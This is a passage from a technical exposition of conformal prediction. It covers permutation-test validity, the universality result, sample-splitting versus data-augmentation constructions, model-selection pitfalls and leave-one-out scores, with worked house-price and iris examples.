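To get a conformal method, let $T(z) = s(z_{n+1}; z)$, the score of the last point. If $s$ is invariant, $T(Z_\sigma)$ depends only on which point $\sigma$ puts last, so the counting from the previous section reduces the sum to $n + 1$ terms and $p$ becomes the conformal p-value. With nine available points, we compute 10 scores instead of 3,628,800. If $s$ is not invariant, the p-value from the full sum is still valid, but we may have to refit the model for every ordering. Tibshirani and colleagues conclude that invariance is a "computational device" and that only the exchangeability of the data is essential.

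The order-dependent score from earlier shows the difference. In every ordering, the last point is at distance 0 from the last element of the list, so $T$ is always 0 and carries no information about the candidate. All the orderings tie, so the p-value is 1 for every candidate and the prediction set contains everything. The full permutation test therefore has 100% coverage, whereas comparing the $n + 1$ scores within a single ordering gave coverage of 0.

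When the full sum is too long, we can sample from it. Draw $M$ random orderings and use

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{m \le M : T(Z_{\pi_m}) \ge T(Z)\}}{M + 1}.$$

A lemma in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) justifies this by showing that a random ordering and $M$ further random reshuffles of it form an exchangeable list. The observed order of exchangeable data is a random ordering of the bag, so its statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the $M + 1$ statistics. With $M = 99$ this takes up to 100 fits for each candidate, which is feasible for a handful of labels but slow for a continuous response.

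Besides saving computing, invariance keeps the order of the data from affecting the prediction set. Let $T$ be 1 if the list is in increasing order and 0 otherwise, and suppose the available numbers arrived as 1, 2, 4. Any candidate above 4 makes the full list increasing. Only one of the 24 orderings is increasing, so the candidate's p-value is 1/24, or about 0.042. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the prediction set is everything up to 4, whereas an invariant score would need 19 points to exclude anything at that level. If the same three numbers had arrived in any other order, the set would have been the whole line. The method is valid, but its conclusion depends on an order that has no bearing on the next value. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, traces the demand for invariance to two general principles of statistics. One of them, the sufficiency principle,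 holds that two data sets with the same sufficient statistic should lead to the same conclusion, and for exchangeable data the bag is a sufficient statistic.

### Every valid method has this form

A result called the universality of conformal prediction limits the alternatives to the method. Suppose a procedure takes the available data and the new features and returns a set with coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$ for every exchangeable distribution. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the set must come from a permutation test with some score. If the set also does not depend on the order of the available points, it is an ordinary conformal prediction set with an invariant score.

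The proof is short. Let $\phi(z) = 1$ if the procedure, given the first $n$ points of the list $z$, excludes the response of the last one, and $\phi(z) = 0$ if it includes it. Coverage means that $\phi$ equals 1 with probability at most $\alpha$ under every exchangeable distribution. One such distribution takes a fixed list $z$ and puts it in random order. Applying the coverage requirement to this distribution gives

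$$\frac{1}{(n+1)!} \sum_\sigma \phi(z_\sigma) \le \alpha$$

for every list $z$. Now use $\phi$ itself as the statistic in the permutation test. If the procedure excludes a candidate, then $\phi = 1$, and the p-value is the share of orderings with $\phi = 1$, which is at most $\alpha$. So the test excludes the candidate too. If the procedure includes the candidate, then $\phi = 0$, every ordering has a statistic at least that large, and the p-value is 1. The test and the procedure agree on every candidate.

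The proof constructs a crude score. It gives a point 1 if the procedure, trained on the other points, would have excluded it, and 0 otherwise. This is enough to show that a score exists, but the theorem does not show which score gives small sets. A later section covers that question.

Universality applies only to methods that are valid for all exchangeable distributions, so it does not cover Fisher's interval, which is guaranteed only for normal data.

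### Independent draws leave some room

Most users of conformal prediction believe that their data are independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If we require coverage only under this stronger assumption, the universality theorem fails, as an example with two coin tosses shows.

Tibshirani and colleagues consider two independent draws that each equal 1 with an unknown probability $q$. The draws differ with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/2. Exchangeable draws can differ with certainty, for example when we draw both tickets from a box that holds one 0 and one 1. Suppose a rule predicts the second draw with the set {0} after seeing a 0, and with {0, 1} after seeing a 1. It misses only when a 0 is followed by a 1. For independent draws this has probability $q(1-q)$, at most 1/4, so the rule has at least 75% coverage. For the box, the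 probability is 1/2, so the coverage is only 50%. No conformal method can exclude any value at the 75% level after a single observation, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/2.

Vovk (2025), in *Inductive randomness predictors*, extends this to any number of scores. Suppose a model fitted beforehand has made errors on nine houses, the largest of them 40,000, and we had decided in advance on a cut of 50,000. If all nine errors are below the cut, we predict that the tenth will be too. If any of them is above it, we return every possible price. For independent draws that exceed the cut with probability $q$, this rule misses with probability $q(1-q)^9$. The worst case is $q = 1/10$, where the probability is 0.039. With $m$ scores in place of nine, the worst case is

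$$\frac{m^m}{(m+1)^{m+1}} \approx \frac{0.37}{m},$$

compared with $1/(m+1)$ for a conformal p-value. So a bounded set at the 95% level is possible with 7 scores instead of 19, and at the 99% level with 37 instead of 99.

It follows that every conformal method based on a model fitted beforehand can be improved if we only need coverage under independent draws. Vovk picks a cut before seeing the scores and replaces the conformal p-value with a smaller one whenever the new score is above the cut and all the others are below it. The new p-value is never larger than the old one and is sometimes smaller, so the original method is "inadmissible" in decision-theoretic terms. Vovk considers the word too harsh here. The gain occurs only around the chosen cut, and it is an open question whether any improved method is clearly more useful in practice.

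Methods that escape universality in this way over-cover for some distributions. The house rule has 96.1% coverage in its worst case but nearly 100% when errors above the cut are very rare. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that conditioning on the bag seems necessary for exact coverage under independent draws, though not for coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$. The underlying fact about the bag is known for continuous distributions and for draws of 0s and 1s, so in those cases a method with exactly $1 - \alpha$ coverage whatever the distribution must be a permutation test.

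The same data can have very different probabilities under the two assumptions. Suppose that $N$ observations are the numbers 1 to $N$, each appearing once, in any order. Under exchangeability this can have probability 1, because the observations could be a random shuffle of those numbers. Vovk shows that if the observations are drawn independently from one distribution, the probability is at most $N!/N^N$, which is 0.6% for $N = 7$ and shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. The difference disappears for infinite sequences, by de Finetti's result on mixtures.

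Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman showed in 2003 that, despite this gap, conformal prediction does not waste most of what independence offers. Vovk recounts their result in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025). But the result contained unspecified constants, and in this theory even a modest constant can mean a factor of $2^{100}$ in a p-value.

*Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) replaces these constants with explicit ones by measuring evidence with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. Any method that is valid for independent draws has a version that is valid under exchangeability, and the ratio of the original method's evidence against a false response to that version's evidence is at most $e \approx 2.72$ on average. No smaller constant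 will do. After nine 0s in a row, for example, the evidence against a 1 coming next can reach 25.8 under independent draws and 10 under exchangeability. Making the method ignore the order of the available points loses no further evidence on average. Vovk concludes that the two kinds of method typically produce similar prediction sets, and that large differences arise only for data that would be surprising as independent draws, such as the numbers 1 to $N$ with no repeats.

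## Scores built by sample splitting

The simplest way to get an invariant score function is to fit it on data that the ranking does not use. Guan and Tibshirani call a method a sample-splitting conformal construction if the score function is independent of the new point and of the points we rank it against, though it may depend on any other data. Usually one data set serves both purposes, so we divide it into fitting points, which determine the score function, and calibration points, whose scores we use for the ranking.

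### The algorithm

For regression with absolute residuals and $n$ available points, the steps are:

1. Divide the points at random into $n_1$ fitting points and $n_2 = n - n_1$ calibration points.
2. Fit a model $\hat f$ to the fitting points.
3. Compute the error $|Y_i - \hat f(X_i)|$ for each calibration point.
4. Let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest of these errors, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n_2+1) \rceil$. If $k > n_2$, let $\hat q = \infty$.
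5. For a new case with features $x$, return the interval from $\hat f(x) - \hat q$ to $\hat f(x) + \hat q$.

With any other score $s(x, y)$, the last step returns every $y$ with $s(x, y) \le \hat q$.

Suppose we have eleven houses, with floor areas in square metres and prices in thousands, and want 75% coverage. The fitting points are four houses of 60, 80, 100 and 120 m², which sold for 200, 240, 300 and 380. The least-squares line through them is price = 10 + 3 × area. The other seven houses are the calibration points:

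| Area | Price | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 190 | 175 | 15 |
| 70 | 214 | 220 | 6 |
| 75 | 260 | 235 | 25 |
| 90 | 271 | 280 | 9 |
| 95 | 335 | 295 | 40 |
| 105 | 306 | 325 | 19 |
| 130 | 388 | 400 | 12 |

With $k = \lceil 0.75 \times 8 \rceil = 6$, the threshold is the sixth smallest error, 25. For a new house of 85 m², the line predicts 265, so the interval runs from 240 to 290. For one of 110 m², it runs from 315 to 365. The line misses each of the four points it was fitted to by only 10, so a threshold based on those errors would be much too small.

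### What the split allows

Once we fix the fitting points, the score is a fixed function of $(x, y)$, so we can build it with any method. We can train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent without shuffling the data, or try fifty models on the fitting points and keep the one we like best. We can also buy a model from a company that does not disclose how it was trained, and then use all our own data for calibration.

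The method also needs only one fit, and each new case after that costs a single evaluation of the model.

Guan and Tibshirani's independence condition is stronger than necessary. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, the calibration points and the new point only need to be exchangeable given the fitting points. This holds whenever all $n + 1$ points are exchangeable, because reordering the calibration points and the new point while keeping the fitting points in place then leaves the joint distribution unchanged. So whatever values the fitting points have, every order of the remaining points is equally likely.

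The rank argument requires only that the calibration points and the new point be exchangeable given the fitting points, which can hold even when they are not independent of the fitting points. If we shuffle a fixed file of 1,000 records and fit a model to the first 500, those records determine which ones are left, so the two halves are dependent. But the remaining records are still in random order, which is all the argument needs. The fitting points may even come from a different population, such as last year's sales or another city, as long as the same condition holds.

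The coverage guarantee assumes that the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable given the fitting points. It is not enough for them to be exchangeable on their own. Suppose a file contains duplicates, so that every calibration house also appears among the fitting points, but the new house does not. The calibration houses and the new house may still be independent draws from one distribution, but they are not exchangeable given the fitting points, because only the new house lacks a duplicate. A nearest-neighbour model then predicts every calibration price perfectly, so $\hat q = 0$ and the coverage is 0 if prices are continuous.

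### What the split costs

Splitting the data leaves fewer points for fitting, which usually makes the model less accurate and the intervals wider, and fewer for calibration, which makes the threshold noisier. A 99% target needs at least 99 calibration points, so a data set of 150 leaves at most 51 for fitting the model.

The result also depends on which points go into which part. If we instead fit the line to the houses of 55, 75, 95 and 130 m² and calibrate on the other seven, the interval for the 85 m² house runs from about 253 to 313 instead of 240 to 290. Both intervals are valid, and the data give no reason to prefer either. A user who tried several splits and reported the most convenient interval would lose the coverage guarantee.

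We can reduce this randomness by combining several splits. Lei and colleagues compute an interval at level $1 - \alpha/N$ from each of $N$ splits and keep only the values that lie in all of them. The chance that at least one interval misses is at most $N \times \alpha/N = \alpha$. But they show that under fairly general conditions the intersection gets wider as $N$ grows, because the stricter level widens the intervals by more than intersecting them narrows the result. They therefore recommend a single split.

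In *Multi Split Conformal Prediction*, Solari and Djordjilović (2021) do not require a value to lie in every interval. They build each interval at level $1 - \alpha(1-\tau)$ and keep the values that lie in more than a share $\tau$ of them. With $\tau = 1/2$ and a 90% target, this is a majority vote among 95% intervals. The true response is excluded only if at least half of the intervals miss it. On average at most 5% of them miss it, so by Markov's inequality the probability that at least half miss it is at most 0.05/0.5 = 10%. The intersection used by Lei and colleagues is the special case $\tau = 1 - 1/N$.

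Markov's inequality is usually loose, so the vote tends to over-cover. *Leave-One-Out Stable Conformal Prediction* (2025) merged 30 splits by majority vote and found average coverage generally above the target. A refinement that uses the exchangeability of the splits gives tighter intervals, but it also tended to over-cover in the same experiments. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) shows that a sequential version of the vote keeps its guarantee however many splits the user merges.

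### How to divide the data

Every split ratio gives valid coverage, so the choice affects only the size and stability of the intervals. An even split is a common default. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, asked which ratio gives the shortest intervals. They assume that the response is an unknown function of the features plus an error whose distribution does not depend on the features. For symmetric errors and absolute residuals, their expansion of the expected length has the form

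$$E(\text{length}) \approx 2q + \frac{A}{n_1^{\beta}} + \frac{B}{n_2},$$

where $2q$ is the length we would get if we knew the function exactly. The second term is the price of estimating the function, and $\beta$ says how fast the model's mean squared error falls as it gets more data. The third term is the price of estimating the threshold. Das and colleagues choose the ratio that makes these two extra terms shrink at the same rate, which means $n_2$ proportional to $n_1^\beta$.

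For least-squares regression, $\beta = 1$, so the two parts should stay in a fixed proportion as the data grow. Models that assume less about the function learn more slowly, so they need a larger share of the data for fitting. For kernel regression, which predicts with a weighted average of nearby responses, $\beta = 4/(4+d)$ with $d$ features. With five features, $n_1$ should grow like $n_2^{2.25}$. For neural networks, only an upper bound on the error is known, so the rule is approximate, but it also gives most of the data to fitting.

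The best fixed proportion depends on the number of features, $d$. With normal errors of variance 1 and a 90% target, the formula gives $A \approx 1.64d$ and $B \approx 8.3$, and about half of $B$ comes from rounding up in $k$. With five features, $A$ is 8.2, so an even split is about right. With fifty features, $A$ is 82, and in a large sample the shortest intervals come from fitting on about three quarters of the data.

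The simulations used five features, 100 to 2,000 points, and 1,000 repetitions for each ratio. For linear regression, a nearly even split gave the shortest intervals at every sample size. For kernel regression, the best share for fitting was about 75% with 300 points. From this, the theory predicts 91% with 2,000 points, which Das and colleagues report closely matched the simulations. They also fitted a neural network to 824 measurements of concrete strength. The best share was 66% in subsets of 206 points, which the theory extrapolates to 88% for the full set, again in agreement with the experiment.

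Minimising the sum of the two terms gives a slightly different split from making them shrink at the same rate. Setting the derivative to zero with $n_1 + n_2$ fixed makes $n_2$ proportional to $n_1^{(1+\beta)/2}$, which predicts a share of 84% instead of 91% in the kernel example. This has little practical effect because the curve is flat near its minimum. By the formula, the extra length at the two shares differs by only about 3%.

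The best split also depends on the goal. If we minimise the mean squared error of the length instead of the average length, the theory for linear regression makes $n_1$ proportional to $\sqrt{n_2}$, so nearly all the data go to calibration. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found that smaller calibration sets improved the point predictions of two neural networks pretrained to predict from tables, but moved coverage further from its target. For one network, TabPFN, a fitting-to-calibration ratio of 2:1 or 1:1 seemed a good compromise. For the other, TabICL, no ratio did well on both measures.

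The procedure of Das and colleagues tries several split ratios on subsets of the data and extrapolates from those that give the shortest intervals. In their experiment, the subsets together covered all 824 points, including those later used for calibration. Choosing a single number this way probably does little harm, but strictly speaking the coverage guarantee no longer applies. A user can avoid the problem by choosing the ratio using only points that are later used for fitting.

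### Using the calibration points twice

The loss of coverage is larger if we use the calibration points to choose the model. Suppose we fit several models, compute $\hat q$ for each on the same calibration points, and report the interval from the model with the smallest $\hat q$. The reported interval can undercover, even though each model's interval would have valid coverage if we had chosen that model in advance.

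An idealised case shows what goes wrong. Let the models be equally good, with errors that are independent of each other, and take nine calibration points and a 90% target. The threshold for each model is the largest of its nine errors. If we rescale the errors to be uniform between 0 and 1, a threshold of $u$ covers a new point with probability $u$. With $M$ models, the coverage of the selected interval is therefore the average of the smallest of $M$ thresholds:

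$$\int_0^1 (1 - u^9)^M \, du.$$

Coverage is 90% for one model, 85.3% for two and 72.9% for ten. The models are equally good, so the selected model just happened to have small calibration errors, and its errors on new points are no smaller than the others'.

For each model on its own, the rank of the new score is uniform. But the model is selected using the calibration points and not the new point. If we swap the new point with a calibration point, a different model may be selected, which changes the scores themselves and not just their order. The scores under the selected model are therefore not exchangeable.

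Real models make similar errors, so the loss of coverage is usually smaller than in this example. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, simulated data with 300 features and fitted each model to a random tenth of them. In one setting with 100 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage was 88.3% when they chose between 2 models, 82.9% with 200 and 81.5% with 1,600. With 200 models, coverage was 80.0% for 50 calibration points and 87.9% for 600. Yang and Kuchibhotla had shown that the loss is at most roughly $\sqrt{\log(2M)/(2n_2)}$ for $M$ models and $n_2$ calibration points, so it shrinks as the calibration set grows.

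Reusing calibration data can also break the guarantee when nobody chooses a model. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) considers procedures that screen cases in several stages, each with its own threshold. Suppose a stage passes on calibration cases with scores at or below the threshold, and nine pass. One of them is the case that set the threshold, so a new case that also passes can never have the largest score of the ten. If the next stage ranks cases by the opposite of the first score and aims at 90% coverage, it achieves only 8/9, or 88.9%. For continuous scores, keeping only the calibration cases strictly below the threshold restores the guarantee, because this drops the case that set it.

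Choosing the model on one part of the calibration data and computing the threshold on the rest restores the coverage guarantee after model selection, but leaves fewer points for each task. Another option is to lower $\alpha$ enough to offset the coverage loss allowed by Yang and Kuchibhotla's bound, but with 100 calibration points and a 90% target, this gives an infinite interval even for two models.

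Liang and colleagues instead include the new point in the selection. For each candidate value $y$, their method, ModSel-CP, adds $(X_{n+1}, y)$ to the calibration points, finds the model with the smallest threshold on this enlarged set, and keeps $y$ if its score under that model is at most the threshold. The selection treats all the points alike, so the resulting score is permutation-invariant and the coverage proof from the previous sections applies. The models stay fixed, so none of them has to be refitted.

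For absolute residuals, the prediction set has a nearly explicit form. Let $\hat q$ be the smallest threshold among the models, computed without the candidate. A model is a competitor if its $(k-1)$-th smallest calibration error is at most $\hat q$, so it could have had the smallest threshold if it had predicted the new point well. The prediction set is the union of the intervals of half-width $\hat q$ around the competitors' predictions.

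In the house example, the line had a threshold of 25 and predicted 265 for the 85 m² house. Suppose a second model predicts 300 and has fifth and sixth smallest calibration errors of 22 and 28. The uncorrected method picks the line and returns 240 to 290. The second model is a competitor because 22 is less than 25, so ModSel-CP adds the interval from 275 to 325 and returns 240 to 325. When good models make similar predictions, as they often do, the union is only slightly wider than a single interval.

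The table compares the methods at a 90% coverage target. The simulation has 50 calibration points and 200 models, and its widths are relative to that of the best single model. The protein structure data set has 500 calibration points and 400 models, the best of which had a width of 14.01.

| Method | Coverage, simulation | Relative width, simulation | Coverage, proteins | Width, proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
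| No correction | 80.0% | 0.80 | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| Extra split | 91.9% | 1.14 | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| Lower $\alpha$ | 100% | infinite | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| ModSel-CP | 89.7% | 1.02 | 89.9% | 14.18 |

ModSel-CP reaches the target coverage to within simulation error and gives narrower sets than the extra split, most clearly when calibration data are scarce. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative that relies on the stability of the selection rule, and extends it to data that arrive one point at a time.

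## Scores built by data augmentation

Sample splitting leaves less data for each task because each point is used either to fit the score or to help rank the new point. Data augmentation uses every point for both by fitting the score to all the available points and the new point together. Guan and Tibshirani define a data-augmentation construction as one whose validity relies on the permutation invariance of the score rather than on independence between the score function and the points it ranks.

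A score fitted beforehand is also permutation-invariant, so Angelopoulos and colleagues treat sample splitting as a special case of the augmented method, which they call full conformal prediction. Below, "data augmentation" means including the new point in the fit.

### Distance from an augmented mean

Guan and Tibshirani's example score is the squared distance of a point from the mean of all $n + 1$ points. Squaring does not change the ranks, so we can work with the unsquared distance.

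Suppose the available numbers are 2, 4, 5 and 9, and we want an 80% prediction set for the next one. Here $k = \lceil 0.8 \times 5 \rceil = 4$, so we drop a candidate $x$ only if it is strictly farther from the mean than all four numbers are. The four numbers add up to 20, so the augmented mean is $(20 + x)/5$. The distances from it are:

| Point | Distance from the mean | If $x = 8$ | If $x = 12$ |
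|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate $x$ | $4\lvert x - 5\rvert/5$ | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | $\lvert x + 10\rvert/5$ | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| 4 | $\lvert x\rvert/5$ | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 5 | $\lvert x - 5\rvert/5$ | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 | $\lvert x - 25\rvert/5$ | 3.4 | 2.6 |

We keep the candidate 8 and drop 12. A high candidate $x$ raises the mean, so 2 is the data point farthest from it. The candidate and 2 are equally far from the mean when $4(x - 5) = x + 10$, which gives $x = 10$. A low candidate lowers the mean, so 9 is the farthest data point, and the two are equally far from the mean when $4(5 - x) = 25 - x$, which gives $x = -5/3$. We keep candidates that tie, so the prediction set runs from $-5/3$ to 10.

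If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, the coverage is exactly $k/(n+1) = 4/5$. We can see this by letting each number in the bag 2, 4, 5, 9, 12 be the new one in turn. If 12 is the new number, the set is the one above, which does not contain 12. If 9 is the new number, the other four give a set from $-4.67$ to 12, which contains 9. The sets also contain the new number when it is 2, 4 or 5. By exchangeability, each of the five is equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the set does not contain the new number is 1/5.

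No split of these four numbers can do this. A finite set at the 80% level needs all four for calibration, so if we use even one to estimate the centre, the set is the whole line. We could choose a centre without looking at the data, but then the set depends on a guess. A centre of 0 gives the set from $-9$ to 9, and a centre of 100 gives the set from 2 to 198, both with 80% coverage.

Data augmentation needs at least four points at this level too, but the same four can also estimate the centre.

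Shafer and Vovk apply the score to the 19 counts from Czuber's urn, which add up to 314. Their 95% set runs from 10 to $214/9 \approx 23.8$, so it contains the whole numbers from 10 to 23. Fisher's interval contains the same whole numbers but assumes a normal distribution. The lower end is the smallest count because a candidate just above 10 is closer to the mean than the 10 already in the data, so it cannot be the farthest point.

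Observations can be whole curves rather than single numbers, as in *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data* (2013). The paper adds a candidate curve to the data and, as an example, scores each curve by its squared distance from the average of all the curves, including the candidate.

### Refitting for every candidate

In regression and classification, the new features $X_{n+1}$ are known and only the response is missing. The procedure for a new case is:

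1. Pick a candidate value $y$ and add the point $(X_{n+1}, y)$ to the $n$ available points.
2. Fit the model to all $n + 1$ points.
3. Compute the score of each of the $n + 1$ points under this model.
4. Keep $y$ if its score is at most the $k$-th smallest of the other $n$ scores, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.
5. Repeat for every other candidate value.

In the previous section, we split the sample, fitting a line to four of the eleven houses and using the other seven to set the threshold. This gave an interval of 240 to 290 (in thousands) for a new house of 85 m², at 75% coverage. With data augmentation, we fit the line to all eleven houses and the new one, with a candidate price for the new house. Here $k = \lceil 0.75 \times 12 \rceil = 9$, so we keep the candidate price if at least three of the eleven other houses have errors at least as large as the new house's.

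The least-squares line fitted to the eleven houses alone predicts 269.0 for the new house. If we add the new house at a price of 300, the refitted line predicts 271.7, an error of 28.3. Only the 95 m² house has an error that large, so the p-value is 2/12, or 0.17, and we drop 300. If we add the new house at 280, its error is 10.0 and eight other houses have larger errors, so the p-value is 9/12 and we keep 280.

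Testing all prices this way gives the interval from 250.4 to 287.6. It is 37 wide, compared with 50 for the split above and 60 for the other split we tried. All three intervals have 75% coverage if there are no ties. The augmented interval is shorter here because the line and the threshold both use all the houses. It also doesn't depend on a random division of the data. On a particular data set, though, a lucky split can give a shorter interval than augmentation.

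For a least-squares line, a formula gives the interval's endpoints without trying each price. For most models, we have to refit on a grid of candidate prices, which *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) calls infeasible for deep neural networks. Guan and Tibshirani chose sample splitting for their classifier to avoid this computation.

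### Trying each label

When there are only a few possible labels, we can carry out the procedure in full. Shafer and Vovk illustrate it with measurements of two species of iris, *setosa* and *versicolor*. They drew 25 plants at random from 100 and used the first 24 to predict the species of the last, whose sepals were 6.8 cm long. A plant's score is the distance between its sepal length and the average for its species. When we try a species for the new plant, we include the plant in that species' average.

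If we label the plant *setosa*, the average for that species is 5.06 and the new plant scores 1.74, the largest of the 25 scores, so the p-value is 1/25, or 0.04. If we label it *versicolor*, the species average is 6.1 and the new plant scores 0.7. One other plant, a *versicolor* with short sepals, scores higher, so the p-value is 2/25, or 0.08. Only *versicolor* has a p-value above 0.05, so the 95% prediction set is {*versicolor*}, which contains the plant's true species.

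The 90% set is empty because both p-values are below 0.1. The plant has the longest sepals in the sample and is unusual for either species. Shafer and Vovk recommend also reporting the larger p-value, which they call "credibility", so that readers can see when neither label fits well.

They then repeated the exercise on 1,000 random samples of 25 plants with a target of 92%. With the score based on species averages, the prediction set included the true species 918 times and contained a single species 474 times. They also tried dividing the distance to the nearest plant of the same species by the distance to the nearest plant of the other. With this score, the set included the true species 959 times but contained a single species only 196 times. Many plants have identical sepal lengths, so this score produces many ties, which raise the coverage and enlarge the sets.

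### Only one refit matters for coverage

The procedure fits a model to many data sets, each with an invented point whose response is a candidate value $y$. For a wrong candidate, the $n + 1$ points are generally not exchangeable and the rank of the candidate's score is not uniform. The coverage guarantee still holds because the prediction set covers the true response if and only if we keep the candidate $y = Y_{n+1}$, and the refit for that candidate uses the $n + 1$ real points, which are exchangeable. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the scores from the other refits "irrelevant" to coverage.

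We refit the model with each candidate because we do not know which one is true. With a good score, the wrong candidates still look unusual after the model has been fitted to them.

We may skip candidates that are unlikely to be the true response, with a known limit on the coverage we lose. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+*, describe the common practice of testing only values within the range of the observed responses. A new response lies outside the range of $n$ earlier ones with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, so with 100 points this lowers coverage by at most two percentage points.

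### A model that passes through every point

Tibshirani's slides describe the augmented method as protected against overfitting because the fit includes the new point. That protection applies only to coverage, so the prediction sets can still be useless.

Suppose we predict house prices by sorting the houses by area, connecting neighbouring points with straight segments, and extending the two end segments outwards. This model passes through every house it was fitted to, so it fails in the same two ways as the earlier nearest-neighbour rule. If we fit it to the eleven houses alone, it has zero error on them and predicts 255.5 for the new house, so the interval shrinks to that single number. With data augmentation, all twelve errors are zero, so we keep every candidate price.

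Sample splitting still gives a usable interval. If we join the points for the four fitting houses, the errors on the seven calibration houses are 0, 1, 6, 14, 30, 32 and 50. The sixth smallest is 32 and the prediction for the new house is 255, so the interval runs from 223 to 287. The model fits its four points perfectly, but this doesn't affect the errors on the other seven.

Barber and colleagues simulated the same failure on a larger scale. They fitted least-squares linear models to 100 points with between 5 and 200 features, aiming for 90% coverage. When several sets of coefficients fitted equally well, they chose the one with the smallest norm. With 100 features or more, the model passed through all 100 points, so intervals based on its errors at those points had zero width and zero coverage. With more than 100 features, the model fitted to the augmented data could also pass through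 the new point, whatever its response, so the prediction set was the whole real line. Their plots show finite lengths because they tested only the observed range of responses. Splitting the data in half kept coverage at about 90% throughout, but the intervals became very long near 50 features, where the number of features matched the number of fitting points and least squares was unstable.

With exactly 100 features, augmentation can reach its coverage target and still be useless. The augmented fit has 101 points, one more than the number of coefficients, so each residual is a weight that depends only on the features, multiplied by a shared number that depends on the responses. Changing the candidate rescales all the residuals together, so their ranks don't change. If the new point's weight is among the 91 smallest, we keep every value. Otherwise we keep only the value that makes all the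 residuals zero. Coverage is $91/101$, or 90.1%, just above the target, but the set is always either the whole line or a single number. This is almost the same as the procedure from the first section that ignores the data.

The size of the set depends on how strongly the candidate pulls the fit towards itself. This pull is called the point's leverage, the amount by which the prediction at a point rises when its response rises by 1. In the example with five numbers, each has a leverage of 1/5. The new house has a leverage of 0.086 in the straight-line fit, so its error grows by 0.914 for each unit we add to its price, and extreme prices soon stand out. A model that passes through every point has a leverage of 1 everywhere, so the error never grows, whatever price we try.

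### Scoring each point with a model fitted to the others

A model that passes through every point can still predict new cases well, but its errors on those points are all zero, so they don't measure how well it predicts. Leave-one-out scores fix this by scoring each of the $n + 1$ points with a model fitted to the other $n$, and they keep the coverage guarantee. *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours* (2014) and Shafer and Vovk's tutorial both define scores this way.

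For the joined dots, the error of the new house is then the distance between its candidate price and 255.5, the value on the segment between its two neighbours. Raising the candidate price by 1 raises this error by 1 if the price is above 255.5, but changes the errors of the two neighbours by at most 0.5 and does not change the others. Extreme prices therefore again give the new house an unusually large error, and the prediction set runs from 222.5 to 296.8.

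The table lists the intervals for the 85 m² house under all four methods.

| Method | Straight line | Joined dots |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the eleven houses, new house left out (no guarantee) | 250.6 to 287.5 | 255.5 only |
| Sample splitting | 240 to 290 | 223 to 287 |
| Data augmentation, one fit to all twelve | 250.4 to 287.6 | every price |
| Data augmentation, leave-one-out scores | 248.5 to 288.2 | 222.5 to 296.8 |

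For the straight line, the method without a guarantee gives almost the same interval as data augmentation, because a line with two coefficients can't overfit eleven points by much. For the joined dots, the leave-one-out interval is somewhat wider than the sample-splitting interval, so using all the data did not help in this example.

The two versions of data augmentation also differ slightly for the straight line. Leaving a point out of a least-squares fit divides its error by 1 minus its leverage. With the mean, all the leverages are equal, so this multiplies every score by the same factor and the prediction set doesn't change. With least-squares lines the set can change, although Shafer and Vovk state that it doesn't. The 120 m² house has a leverage of 0.25, so leaving it out raises its error by a third, which moves the lower end of the interval from 250.4 to 248.5.

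Some scores only make sense in the leave-one-out form. One example is the distance from a number to its nearest neighbour, which would always be 0 if a number counted as its own neighbour. Suppose the data are 0, 1, 9 and 10 and the target is 80%. Each number is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, so we drop a candidate exactly when it is more than 1 away from all four. The prediction set consists of two intervals, from $-1$ to 2 and from 8 to 11. The distance from the mean would give a single interval from $-3.3$ to 13.3, most of which lies between or outside the two groups.

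This flexibility can be a nuisance to a user who wants a simple interval. *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction* (2025) argues that, for scores built from complicated models, we can rarely both compute the prediction set exactly and control its shape. It proposes using quadratic polynomials of the data as scores instead.

Leave-one-out scores take more computation because each candidate needs $n + 1$ fits instead of one. For least squares, the leverage formula avoids the extra fits, and *Accelerating Conformal Prediction via Approximate Leave-One-Out* (Cong and Liu, 2026) develops an approximate version for a wider class of models. The classical jackknife takes less computation because it leaves the new point out of every fit, so the models don't have to be refitted for each candidate. However, it has no coverage guarantee, and in Barber and colleagues' simulation its coverage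 fell to about 50% when the number of features equalled the number of points. A later section describes a modified version that has a guarantee.

### The two constructions side by side

*Hedging predictions in machine learning* describes the choice between data augmentation and sample splitting as a trade-off between smaller prediction sets and less computing. For 1,000 new houses and a grid of 100 candidate prices, data augmentation needs 100,000 model fits, while sample splitting needs one.

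| | Sample splitting | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Data that fit the score | The fitting points only | All $n$ available points and the new point with a candidate value |
| Points in the ranking | The calibration points and the new point | All $n + 1$ points |
| What must be exchangeable | The calibration points and the new point, given the fitting points | All $n + 1$ points |
| What the score must satisfy | Nothing, as any training method will do | Permutation invariance |
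| Number of fits | One in total | One per candidate value for each new case, or $n + 1$ with leave-one-out scores |
| Use of the data | Each point serves either for fitting or for calibration | Each point serves for both |
| Data needed for a finite set | At least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration points, plus the fitting points | At least $1/\alpha - 1$ points in total |
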